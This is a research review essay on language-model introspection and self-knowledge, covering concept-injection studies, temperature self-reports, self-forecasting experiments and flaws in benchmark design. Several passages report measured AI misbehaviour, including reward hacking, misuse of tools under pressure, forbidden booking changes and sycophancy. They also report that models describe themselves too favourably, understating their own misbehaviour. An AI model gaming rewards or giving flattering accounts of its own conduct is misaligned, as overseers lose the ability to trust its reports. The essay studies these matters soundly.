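*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Features in its later layers, which the study calls gates, normally push the model towards answering no. An injected concept activates many features in earlier layers that suppress these gates, so the model can say yes. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

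The ability to detect an injection appears only after a model's initial training on text. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose developers had published every stage of training, the false alarms stopped after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Models also seem to learn to deny having inner states. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. A model's statement that it notices nothing may therefore partly reflect its training in what an assistant should say.

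Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the yes-or-no question with one about location. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in the prompt, or nowhere, and asked three small models which position it was. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, while the models averaged 44% to 66%. These figures are for 100 concepts taken from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials, so they overstate how well the model would do with a random concept. The researchers also found that one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports a position at all, and that one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. When they redirected those later heads to a different position, the models most often reported that position.

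### The reality check

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues dispute three claims that models monitor their own internal states. The first comes from Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who used a model's activations to label sentences, showed the model some of the labelled sentences, and found that it could predict the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the words alone, before any layer of the model had processed them, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When they created labels that still depended on the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label.

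They raise the same objection to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models predicted how strongly they held to a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a prompt contradicted it. A predictor that saw only a pair of names, such as France and Rome, got 48% to 57% of the labels right, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

Concept injection is harder to explain this way, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it tests privileged access, but dispute that the models detect interference with their activations. In Lindsey's trials, the claims "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama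 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials.

That result alone doesn't prove much, because the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, and neither answer describes a strange instruction. But when Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the cases apart. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also acknowledge that a model could pass their test without second-order computation, so the test can show that a claim is poorly supported but can't prove it true.

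Zou and colleagues provide some evidence that models are sensitive to meaningful disturbances in particular, rather than to anything unusual. Their models failed to locate random patterns of the same size as the injected concepts, and seldom picked out a position where the concept merely appeared as a word in the text. Lindsey likewise found that Opus 4.1 detected random patterns less often than concepts, even when he made the random patterns much stronger. These results don't show that the models can identify where a disturbance came from.

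Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found direct evidence that models often don't distinguish an injected concept from the content of an image. When they injected a concept into Gemma and showed it a blank image, Gemma increasingly reported the concept as an object in the image as the injection got stronger, in up to 51% of trials. When the image contained an object, Gemma's rate of correctly reporting the injected thought fell from 35% to 3%.

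### From artificial states to ordinary self-reports

When a model correctly identifies an injected concept, it shows that something inside a model can cause a true report that nobody could have produced from the conversation alone. Neither human text nor text about AI can explain why a model names bread when an experimenter has injected the concept of bread. But the model's everyday statements about itself may not arise in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding by carrying the one was also fluent and confident, but apparently wrong.

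An injected concept is also unusually easy to notice, because it is a single strong pattern that the experimenter maintains throughout the reply, and the prompt tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept. Weaker natural signals, such as doubt about an answer, may be harder still to report.

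The success rate also matters. Suppose a model reports a state 20% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. If the state had an even chance of being present, a report that nothing is there lowers that chance only to 44%. A positive report would be conclusive, but 100 trials without a false alarm can't establish that the false-alarm rate is zero, because they are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if the state occurs in one conversation in 100, only about 6% of the model's positive reports would be correct.

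Rewording the prompt can also make false alarms much more common. After one such change, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, though none had been injected. It usually named something it associated with the picture, such as loyalty for a dog.

Some evidence suggests that practice at reporting artificial states can improve ordinary reports. Plunkett and colleagues found that further training on accurate reports of the random preferences also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. However, natural preferences may resemble human ones, so an outside observer with common sense might also guess many of them.

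These experiments planted habits, preferences and concepts, and a model that can report those may still have no information about how often it succeeds at a task. Vaugrante and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly, but they asked the models whether they were harmful, not how many questions they would get right. Researchers could make a model worse at one narrow skill, such as recognising flags, without giving it any text about the change. If the model then predicted a lower score for itself on flags, while its predictions for its other skills and for other AI models stayed the same, it would be hard to explain the change as imitation of text it was trained on.

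## Is the answer about this model or about AI in general?

Earlier text may well describe a model's ordinary behaviour, though not a habit that an experimenter has just planted in it. For example, a chatbot that admits it gives in too easily to users who disagree with it is probably not repeating what people say about themselves. But people have written a great deal about chatbots that do this, so a self-description can be quite unlike a human one and still be generic. To find out whether it is about the particular model, researchers compare it with the model's description of AI in general, with other models' descriptions of themselves, and with how all these models behave.

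### A setting that people don't have

The dispute over sampling temperature is a small example of the problem. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* contrasts two self-reports by Google's Gemini. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comsa and Shanahan attribute this description to mimicry of human writers. They chose temperature as the subject of the other self-report because people have nothing that directly corresponds to it, so a correct answer could not be mimicry of that kind.

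The temperature T affects only the last step of generation. The network gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

A token that scores 2 points higher than another is about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, but only 2.7 times as likely at T = 2. The network never receives T as an input, so it can only infer the setting from the words that come out.

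When Comsa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it mostly replied that it didn't have one, and it sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They then told Gemini that it did have a temperature, and set the temperature low. Gemini listed the usual signs of high and low temperatures, noted that its recent replies had been consistent and accurate, and correctly concluded that its temperature was relatively low. At a high setting, it again replied that it didn't have a temperature.

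Even Gemini's correct answer about its temperature setting looks like general knowledge about language models applied to a sample of text. Comsa and Shanahan accept that Gemini's training data probably included explanations of temperature. The answer still meets their permissive definition of introspection, because the real setting influenced the text, which in turn influenced the answer.

In the replication by Song and colleagues, who reject this definition, neither the model that wrote a sentence nor an outside model could judge the temperature better than chance. The comparison put the model that wrote the sentence at a disadvantage, because it had to answer at its own, possibly high, temperature, while the outside models ran at zero. But models had no advantage on their own sentences under equal conditions either. An advantage was possible in principle, because a model rereading its own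 text might detect that it had assigned many of the words a low probability.

Whichever definition is right, the evidence from both sides suggests that the models were judging how the text read, using what they had learned about high and low temperatures. Because people don't have a temperature setting, the models can't have been copying human self-descriptions, but they could still have been relying on text about AI.

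### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested self-reports about behaviour on a much larger scale. Their nine evaluations cover knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy (giving in to users), reward hacking (choosing a wrong answer because it earns points), lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by agents. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

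Each evaluation measures a model's behaviour under several conditions, which in the sycophancy evaluation are academic subjects. The model answers questions on each subject, a user insists on a different answer, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. A good forecast is higher for subjects where the model gives in more often.

Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of making such forecasts. The methods differed in how much information the forecaster had, whom the question was about, and whether it asked for a percentage or a choice. The researchers chose the settings for each method on one part of the data and wrote down what they expected to find. They then scored the forecasts once on the rest. These are the average correlations with behaviour for the main methods:

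| Information available | Who forecast, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about "you" | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.16 |
| The model's record under other conditions | The model, about "you" | 0.19 |
| The model's record under other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
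| The exact test questions | The model, about "you" | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody asked | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact questions, the estimated difference between asking about "you" and asking about AI in general was −0.03 (interval −0.10 to 0.03). Frontier models' plain self-reports were also not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The estimated improvement was 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest gain is still possible.

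The 0.35 for other models overstates the case against self-knowledge. It comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their random errors, while the 0.24 comes from one model at a time. A fairer test compares each model's forecasts about itself with its own behaviour, and then with the behaviour of each of the other models. The correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for the others', so the forecasts fitted other models almost as well as the model that made them.

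Equal scores for "you" and "AI in general" could also mean that a model asked about AI in general uses itself as the example. Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of this when six models predicted how another, named model would do on knowledge questions. The forecasts correlated at 0.28 with the forecasters' own results and at 0.21 with the named model's results. Reading a question apparently makes a model start to work out its own answer, even when the forecast is about another model. But this was probably not the main source of the forecasts, because they did not fit the forecaster's own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour.

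The wording could also have hidden a difference, because the original description of the situation addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the instructions in the third person for the six smaller models and changed only the subject of the final question. With the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.37 when that subject was "you" and 0.38 when it was AI in general.

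Forecasts about "you" based on the exact questions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour (interval 0.05 to 0.20) after controlling for other models' behaviour. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or information in the questions that the other models' average didn't capture but an outsider could also have found.

### How much there was to know

A model can't show that it knows its own peculiarities in a behaviour where it has almost no peculiarities, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to one model. They first had to allow for noise. Suppose a model's accuracy is about 70% in a typical subject and varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 questions per subject, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points. About 68% of the variance in the measured scores then reflects real differences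 between subjects, so the highest correlation that forecasts could reach, called the noise ceiling, is √0.68, or about 0.83.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceilings by simulating repeated measurements, and left out any combination of model and evaluation in which less than half the variance was real. Their estimate of the model-specific share is

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. The squared term is the share of the real variation that other models' behaviour predicts. The remainder is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, since some of a model's peculiarities may be impossible for it to report. It also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

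The table shows this share for six of the evaluations, along with the correlations for forecasts based on the exact questions. For agents, which worked on simulated airline bookings, these forecasts used only the start of the task.

| Behaviour | Model-specific share | Model about "you" | Model about AI in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of academic subjects | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
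| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Misuse of tools under pressure | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Handing a customer to a human | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Forbidden changes to a booking | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

For knowledge, a share of 0.04 means that the other models' average reaches √0.96, or 98%, of the noise ceiling, so perfect self-knowledge could improve on it by only two percentage points. Failing to find self-knowledge there is therefore very weak evidence that models lack it. This is unfortunate, because knowledge is the only one of the nine evaluations that measures an ability. Kim and Moon's vision models differed more from one another, so their failure to forecast their own weak points is stronger evidence.

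The behaviours with large shares are more informative. On the two airline measures, asking about "you" gave correlations 0.20 higher than asking about AI in general. Other models' answers about themselves gave gains at least as large, 0.21 and 0.24, so the improvement need not reflect self-knowledge. Each airline correlation also uses only seven conditions, so for a single model it has a standard error of about 0.4. Demographic bias is a better test, with 33 conditions and a share of 0.76, and the three kinds of forecast were about equally good there.

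### A shift in the model's favour

Models consistently forecast more favourable results when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they forecast rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On knowledge, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher with the description and 2 points higher with the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their main comparisons.

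The models' self-reports were also too low. For misusing tools under pressure, plain self-reports averaged 42 points below the measured rates, because every model said it would never do it. Explaining exactly what the test measured didn't help. After the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for the points, its average forecast of its own rate fell from 75% to zero.

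Some of this may come from how models interpret the question. They often stated a principle, such as "I would not", when asked what they would do, but estimated a frequency when asked about AI assistants. Stating principles could explain the low forecasts for misbehaviour, but not why models gave themselves higher scores for knowledge. Models might have picked up the bias from human text, since people also tend to describe themselves favourably, but training to be a good assistant is at least as likely a source.

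For someone deciding whether to trust a model, the bias matters more than the weak correlation. With the exact questions, forecasts about "you" were 9 points too low on average, compared with 2 points for forecasts about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend asking about AI in general, or using measurements of a similar model, when nobody can test the model itself.

### Training a model on its own record

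If models lack self-knowledge because nothing in their training rewards it, developers could try to train it in. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using a tendency that differs between models. They measured how much more often each model agreed with a statement about its behaviour when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then trained each model to predict its own rate of "yes" answers for groups of example questions, and tested it on kinds of question left out of the training.

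The models learned to describe their own tendency, but the training also changed it. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before the training and at only 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. Gemma-4-31B changed much less, and its predictions fitted its behaviour before and after training about equally well. Developers therefore have to measure a model's behaviour again after such training, or they may mistake an accurate description of its old behaviour for one of its current behaviour.

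The training can also make self-reports more accurate by making the model more typical. It raised the correlation between Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, so a generic description would have become more accurate too. Gemma's self-reports improved more than a generic description would have on demographic bias, but not on knowledge or sycophancy.

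Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new questions rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can learn to report an answer that is already forming inside it, while its rate of behaviour over many situations is not present in any single run of the network. They did not test this hypothesis inside the models.

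Even in single cases, a model doesn't always predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on true and false claims about their own behaviour, such as how they would respond to a changed prompt, and also trained them on each other's data. Both kinds of training helped a great deal, but each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself.

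### Comparing a model with its near-twins

When a model predicts itself better than another model can predict it, the reason may be that the two models are too different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models. Some were very different from each other, while others were versions of the same model that started training from different random numbers.

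Their test compares what a model answers with the probabilities that it assigns to text, which serve as the ground truth. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in one detail, the direct measure of the model's preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P(S) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. For the other measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and recorded how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. With two sentences in one prompt, they used both orders and averaged the results, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

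If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches another model's, even a very similar model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu began with 1,048 sentence pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model gets right can't show differences between models. Models answered well above chance with both methods, so they understood the task.

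The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The correlation between its answers and another model's probabilities was hardly lower for sister models, and only about 0.03 lower for unrelated ones. After controlling for how similar two models' probabilities were, Song and colleagues found that a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities no more than expected, and in some comparisons slightly less.

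A second version of the test used word prediction, in which a model chose the better of two words to continue a text. It drew 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings had no correct choice that could lead all the models to the same answer, so a private connection between a model's answers and its probabilities should have been easier to see, but none appeared there either.

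Near-twin models provide a weaker test than unrelated ones because their probabilities are so similar. Suppose a model's answers depended only on its own probabilities and correlated with them at 0.25, and a sister model's probabilities correlated with the first model's at 0.95. The answers would correlate with the sister's probabilities at about 0.24, and a difference of 0.01 is very hard to detect. The difference was small even for unrelated models, which is better evidence that the answers rested mostly on knowledge the models shared.

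The questions also asked about English, not about what the model would write. A person who calls a sentence grammatical is not describing their own habits, and may well reject sentences they sometimes say. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models judge grammar by something other than their own probabilities, but weaker evidence about whether they could report those probabilities if asked.

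Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's team may have found an advantage in self-prediction because they did not control for similarity between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, which does not require awareness of how it processes them. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when researchers train models to explain activations, the model that produced the activations usually does better than another model.

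### Predicting arbitrary choices

Models should have the best chance of showing self-knowledge on choices that are fairly arbitrary, because neither human text nor text about AI would supply the answer. *Me, Myself, and π* tests this without any special training, in four tasks:

- In word prediction, the model says what a particular word near the start of its answer will be, before writing the answer.
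- In the dilemma task, it predicts how likely it would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step.
- In prompt recognition, it reads a text that it wrote and picks which of several similar prompts produced it.
- In the clue game, it writes ten clues for a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

The dilemmas work much like divergent items. The researchers generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three judge models clearly disagreed, so a general idea of what AI systems choose would not have been enough to predict a particular model's choices. Each model predicted its own choices, and other models predicted them too for comparison. Across all tasks combined, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), and the paper bases its claim of privileged access on this result.

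The overall result hides large differences between the tasks. The paper lists average scores for ten models and, in a separate row, for "self introspection". If that row gives the average for models judging themselves, as it appears to, the self-advantage comes from only two of the four tasks:

| Task | Models judging themselves | Average of the ten listed models |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 54.6% | 52.3% |
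| Dilemmas | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Prompt recognition | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Clue game | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The clue game was too easy to be informative because every model scored above 90%. In word prediction, the ten models' average is only about two points below the score for self-prediction, so the choices were apparently less arbitrary than intended, perhaps because many answers open with the same few words. Only the dilemmas show a sizeable advantage, but the paper does not control for similarity between models, whereas Song, Mahowald and Hu did.

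The paper has separate evidence from the dilemmas, where GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would choose after reasoning was closer to its actual choices than its immediate answer was. The paper measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident errors heavily. If the model chose an action 60% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer of 95% would have a divergence of 0.56, while a prediction of 50% would have a divergence of 0.02. GPT-5.2 could therefore have improved simply by being less confident when asked to predict. A stronger test would compare its predictions with another model's predictions about GPT-5.2, or with a constant 50%.

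In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its answers to certain questions. Afterwards, it was better at predicting those words, although no training example had asked it to. General text about AI can't explain the improvement, because the words were random. But the researchers allowed it to reply only with one of the 50 words from the training, so it could have ignored the request for a prediction and started its usual answer. Critics suspect the same happened in Binder's experiment.

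### Questions on which models disagree

The best evidence that information about abilities can be specific to one model comes from that model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict its correct answers better than another model's activations do. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations after reading the question, and the others used different models' activations after reading the same question.

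On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than another model's activations did. Gemma's had a slight advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may have represented the questions better. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. An outside probe could therefore do well by predicting the success of the model it was reading, much like the predictor in the worked example that had information only about AI systems in general.

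Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's activations did, in all nine combinations of model and question set. On mathematics, a model's own activations still had no advantage, and for one set of school-level problems another model's activations were mostly better. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B, its own activations had the advantage on two of the three factual sets, and the factual results for the original models generally held.

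The advantage for facts is small. In the analysis with the larger model, it was at most 0.034 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Judging from the published figures, the models' own probes scored only about 0.48 to 0.57 on these questions. So the activations contained some private information about factual success, but far too little to reliably predict which of two disagreeing models was right. Using the best layer instead of the average raised the advantage to as much as 0.081.

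Testing only on disagreements could also exaggerate the advantage. When Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will answer correctly, a probe trained on all the questions predicts that Llama will too. On the questions where they disagree, this prediction is always wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from this error in the outside probe. But the error could only occur if Gemma's activations contained information about Gemma's success that didn't apply to Llama, which would itself be model-specific. The lack of an advantage in mathematics also suggests that selecting questions this way doesn't automatically create one.

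Ashuach and colleagues think the difference between facts and mathematics comes from memory. Two models may have learned different facts, and traces of whether a model has retrieved the fact it needs could build up as it processes a question. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which is consistent with this explanation. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can detect. Even for facts, much of the signal came from the subject matter. When the researchers kept only the names and nouns from each question, the probes retained 54% to 75% of their performance above chance.

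The models in this study never said anything about themselves, so it is unclear whether they could report this information or act on it. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, different models were no better at choosing which factual questions to answer than at choosing which reasoning problems to answer. Researchers could connect the two findings by asking each model to estimate its chance of success on questions where models disagree, then testing whether that estimate predicts the model's own result better than another model's estimate about itself does.

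## Design faults that recur across the experiments

Questions on which two models disagree make a good test of self-knowledge only if the disagreement reflects a consistent difference in ability. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of answering any question in a set correctly. If each tries every question once, one will be right and the other wrong on about 42% of them purely by luck, and neither model could use self-knowledge to predict which of them would be right. Other design faults can also make a model look more or less self-aware than it is, but most are fairly easy to fix.

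### Questions chosen because the model failed them

Experimenters who want questions that are hard for a model often run it once and keep the ones it got wrong. Scoring the model on those same answers can make it look overconfident even when its predictions are accurate. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and predicts 70% for each. It will get about 300 wrong on the first run. Its score on those 300 is zero, so it looks overconfident by 70 points. If it tried them again, it would get about 210 right, the 70% it predicted.

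Researchers can remove the effect of luck by choosing questions with one set of attempts and scoring the model on another, but selection can still bias the result. Suppose instead that the model always solves 700 of the questions and never solves the other 300, and again gives itself a 70% chance on each. Its confidence is right on average, though it can't tell which questions it will solve. If researchers select the 300 it failed, it will fail them again and still look 70 points overconfident. They should therefore measure calibration on questions they haven't selected by the model's results. They can still use selected questions to test discrimination, if the selection includes both easy and hard ones.

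*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a well-known benchmark, has this second problem. It includes only expert-level questions that several leading models had failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and reviewers approved 2,500 of them for the final set. Eight models then got between 2.7% and 13.4% right, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise when questions exceed their capabilities.

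The models mostly failed again on these later attempts, so luck explains little of the error. But the filter would produce a large error even for a well-calibrated model. If a model is 90% confident on ten questions and gets nine right, the filter keeps only the one it got wrong. Some of the overconfidence is surely real, since a model asked how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports has good reason to doubt its answer. We can't tell how much is real without the questions the filter removed.

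A loose filter has the opposite problem: it keeps questions that models nearly always get right. For their exam of elementary questions, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question if any of five models made at least one error in four tries. A question that each of the five models answers correctly 98% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of passing. A model is right to be confident about such a question. The forecast also has to specify what counts as success. The best five models reached 100% on a measure that allowed for repeated tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time on every close variant of a question.

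Requiring a model to fail a question repeatedly filters out lucky and unlucky guesses. A model that solves a question 70% of the time has only a 0.24% chance of failing it five times in a row. In *HumanSightBench*, eight models all failed 461 of the 2,876 questions (16%) in each of three runs, which can't be bad luck. However, questions with wrong official answers are the most likely to pass this filter, because a model that solves one correctly is still marked wrong.

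Suppose 2% of 1,000 questions have wrong official answers and a model fails 10% of the rest. A filter that keeps only the questions the model is marked wrong on would keep 98 real failures and 20 faulty questions, so 17% of the final set would be faulty. Something like this may have happened in *Humanity's Last Exam*. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. If a model is confident and right about such a question, the test counts it as overconfident. Experts therefore need to check the answers again after filtering, even if they checked them before.

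Choosing questions that one model failed also makes comparisons between models unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared how models ranked before and after such filtering. A model's rank never improved when the filter used the same pretrained model it was built on. If researchers choose questions that one model failed and then compare its self-forecasts with another model's, the first model will look less calibrated than it is.

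Patterns found in one part of the data should be checked on data that was kept back. In the first part of their data, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour mainly on knowledge and on misusing tools. In the part they had kept back, the advantage was 0.03 for knowledge and −0.11 for misusing tools. If they had looked only at the first part, they might have reported self-knowledge in two areas where the result was probably due to chance.

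### Weaknesses that everyone has read about

A model that reports miscounting letters may have been trained on text about both the weakness and its popular explanation. GPT-4o, for example, receives "strawberry" as three tokens ("st", "raw" and "berry"), and many people blame this split for models' trouble counting the r's in the word.

Tokenization may not explain, or may only partly explain, why models miscount letters. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, had eight models count every letter in 10,000 words. The best model made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most models did in more than half. Errors had a rank correlation of only 0.14 to 0.30 with the number of tokens in a word, but 0.45 to 0.72 with the number of repeated letters. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CHARBENCH*, found something similar with seven models. When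 a model had to count one particular letter, the correlation between getting it right and the number of tokens averaged −0.05, compared with −0.31 for how often the letter occurred.

These results don't rule out tokens as a cause of the errors. All the models in both studies read tokens, so comparing words with more or fewer tokens can't show how a model that reads single letters would do. Splitting a word into more tokens might also help by exposing more of its letters and hurt by spreading them over more pieces. Uzan and Pinter did find that models were worse at locating letters inside longer tokens, as the popular explanation would predict. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) report that most models seem to have learned how their tokens are spelled but fail to use this when they manipulate text. A model that attributes its counting errors to tokens is therefore giving a common explanation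 that the evidence supports only in part.

Less famous tasks of the same kind would make a better test. Uzan and Pinter gave their models four:

| Share correct | Count one letter | Count the different letters | Find a letter's first position | Find its last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 52% | 29% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81% | 45% | 54% | 41% |
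| Average of seven models | 77% | 48% | 44% | 32% |

Counting how often a letter appears in a word, which models are famous for getting wrong, was the easiest of the four tasks. Uzan and Pinter suspect that developers had fixed the problem after so much publicity. A model that repeats text about AI would probably name this task as its weak point, while one with accurate self-knowledge would say it was worse at finding a letter's position. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much better at counting the different letters in a word than at finding a letter's first position, while Llama was better at finding the position. If both models had predicted this correctly, general text about AI would be a poor explanation. These models are old, and current ones might need much longer strings before they made enough errors to compare.

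None of these three studies asked the models to predict their scores. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether models know facts about themselves, comes closer. Some of its questions ask how many tokens are in a string of rare words. In an example on Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page, the older model davinci-002 answered 12 for "Bramantesque procrastination lit", which has 7. People don't read in tokens, so a model can't get the right count by imitating what they write about their own reading. But the question tests whether the model can count tokens, not whether it knows how well it counts them, and anyone can get the answer by running the tokenizer.

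Other questions in the dataset ask the model to predict the word it would give as a random continuation of a text. In one case the expected answer was "Arena." and OpenAI's o1-mini replied "Answer: Arena". The grader counted this as wrong, apparently because the format didn't match. Such strict grading measures both how well a model follows instructions and what it knows about itself. Researchers could test self-knowledge more directly by asking for a count and the chance that it is right, and accepting answers in any format.

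### Human baselines that describe the wrong people

Most tests of the human-text explanation depend on knowing what is easy for people, but many experimenters have guessed at this. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that reviewers judged easy to solve without expert knowledge. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used another model's ratings, and Ackerman used the tested model's own estimates for part of his analysis.

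Assuming that people would easily solve the problems that models fail is especially risky. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave people and models the same 160 problems, which involve inferring the best explanation. People got 84.6% right on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed. On the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, people did slightly worse than chance.

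Misjudging what people find hard can make imitation look like self-knowledge. Suppose an experimenter picks 100 questions that a model fails and assumes people find them all easy, but people struggle with 40. If the model only repeats what people find hard, it will express doubt about those 40. The experimenter will then credit it with recognising 40 of its own failures, believing that a model imitating people would have been confident on all 100.

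Small samples are another problem. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human score of 83.7%, averaged over nine participants. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for that average extends about 8 points either side. The benchmark's website used to carry the claim that the human score beat every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the claim is now crossed out. Nine participants were too few to establish a 1.8-point gap.

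Even a large sample can come from the wrong population. The human difficulty figures for the AMC problems come from students who chose to enter a mathematics competition and worked under a time limit. Many adults who write about mathematics online would fail to solve a problem that these students found moderately difficult. Test conditions should also match, but Hou and colleagues compared models on text versions of psychological tasks with people who had done the originals.

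A model may repeat how hard people think a task is, so researchers need to record people's expectations as well as their success rates. Cash and colleagues collected both in their drawing game, and more of these experiments could do the same.

### Abilities that change between versions

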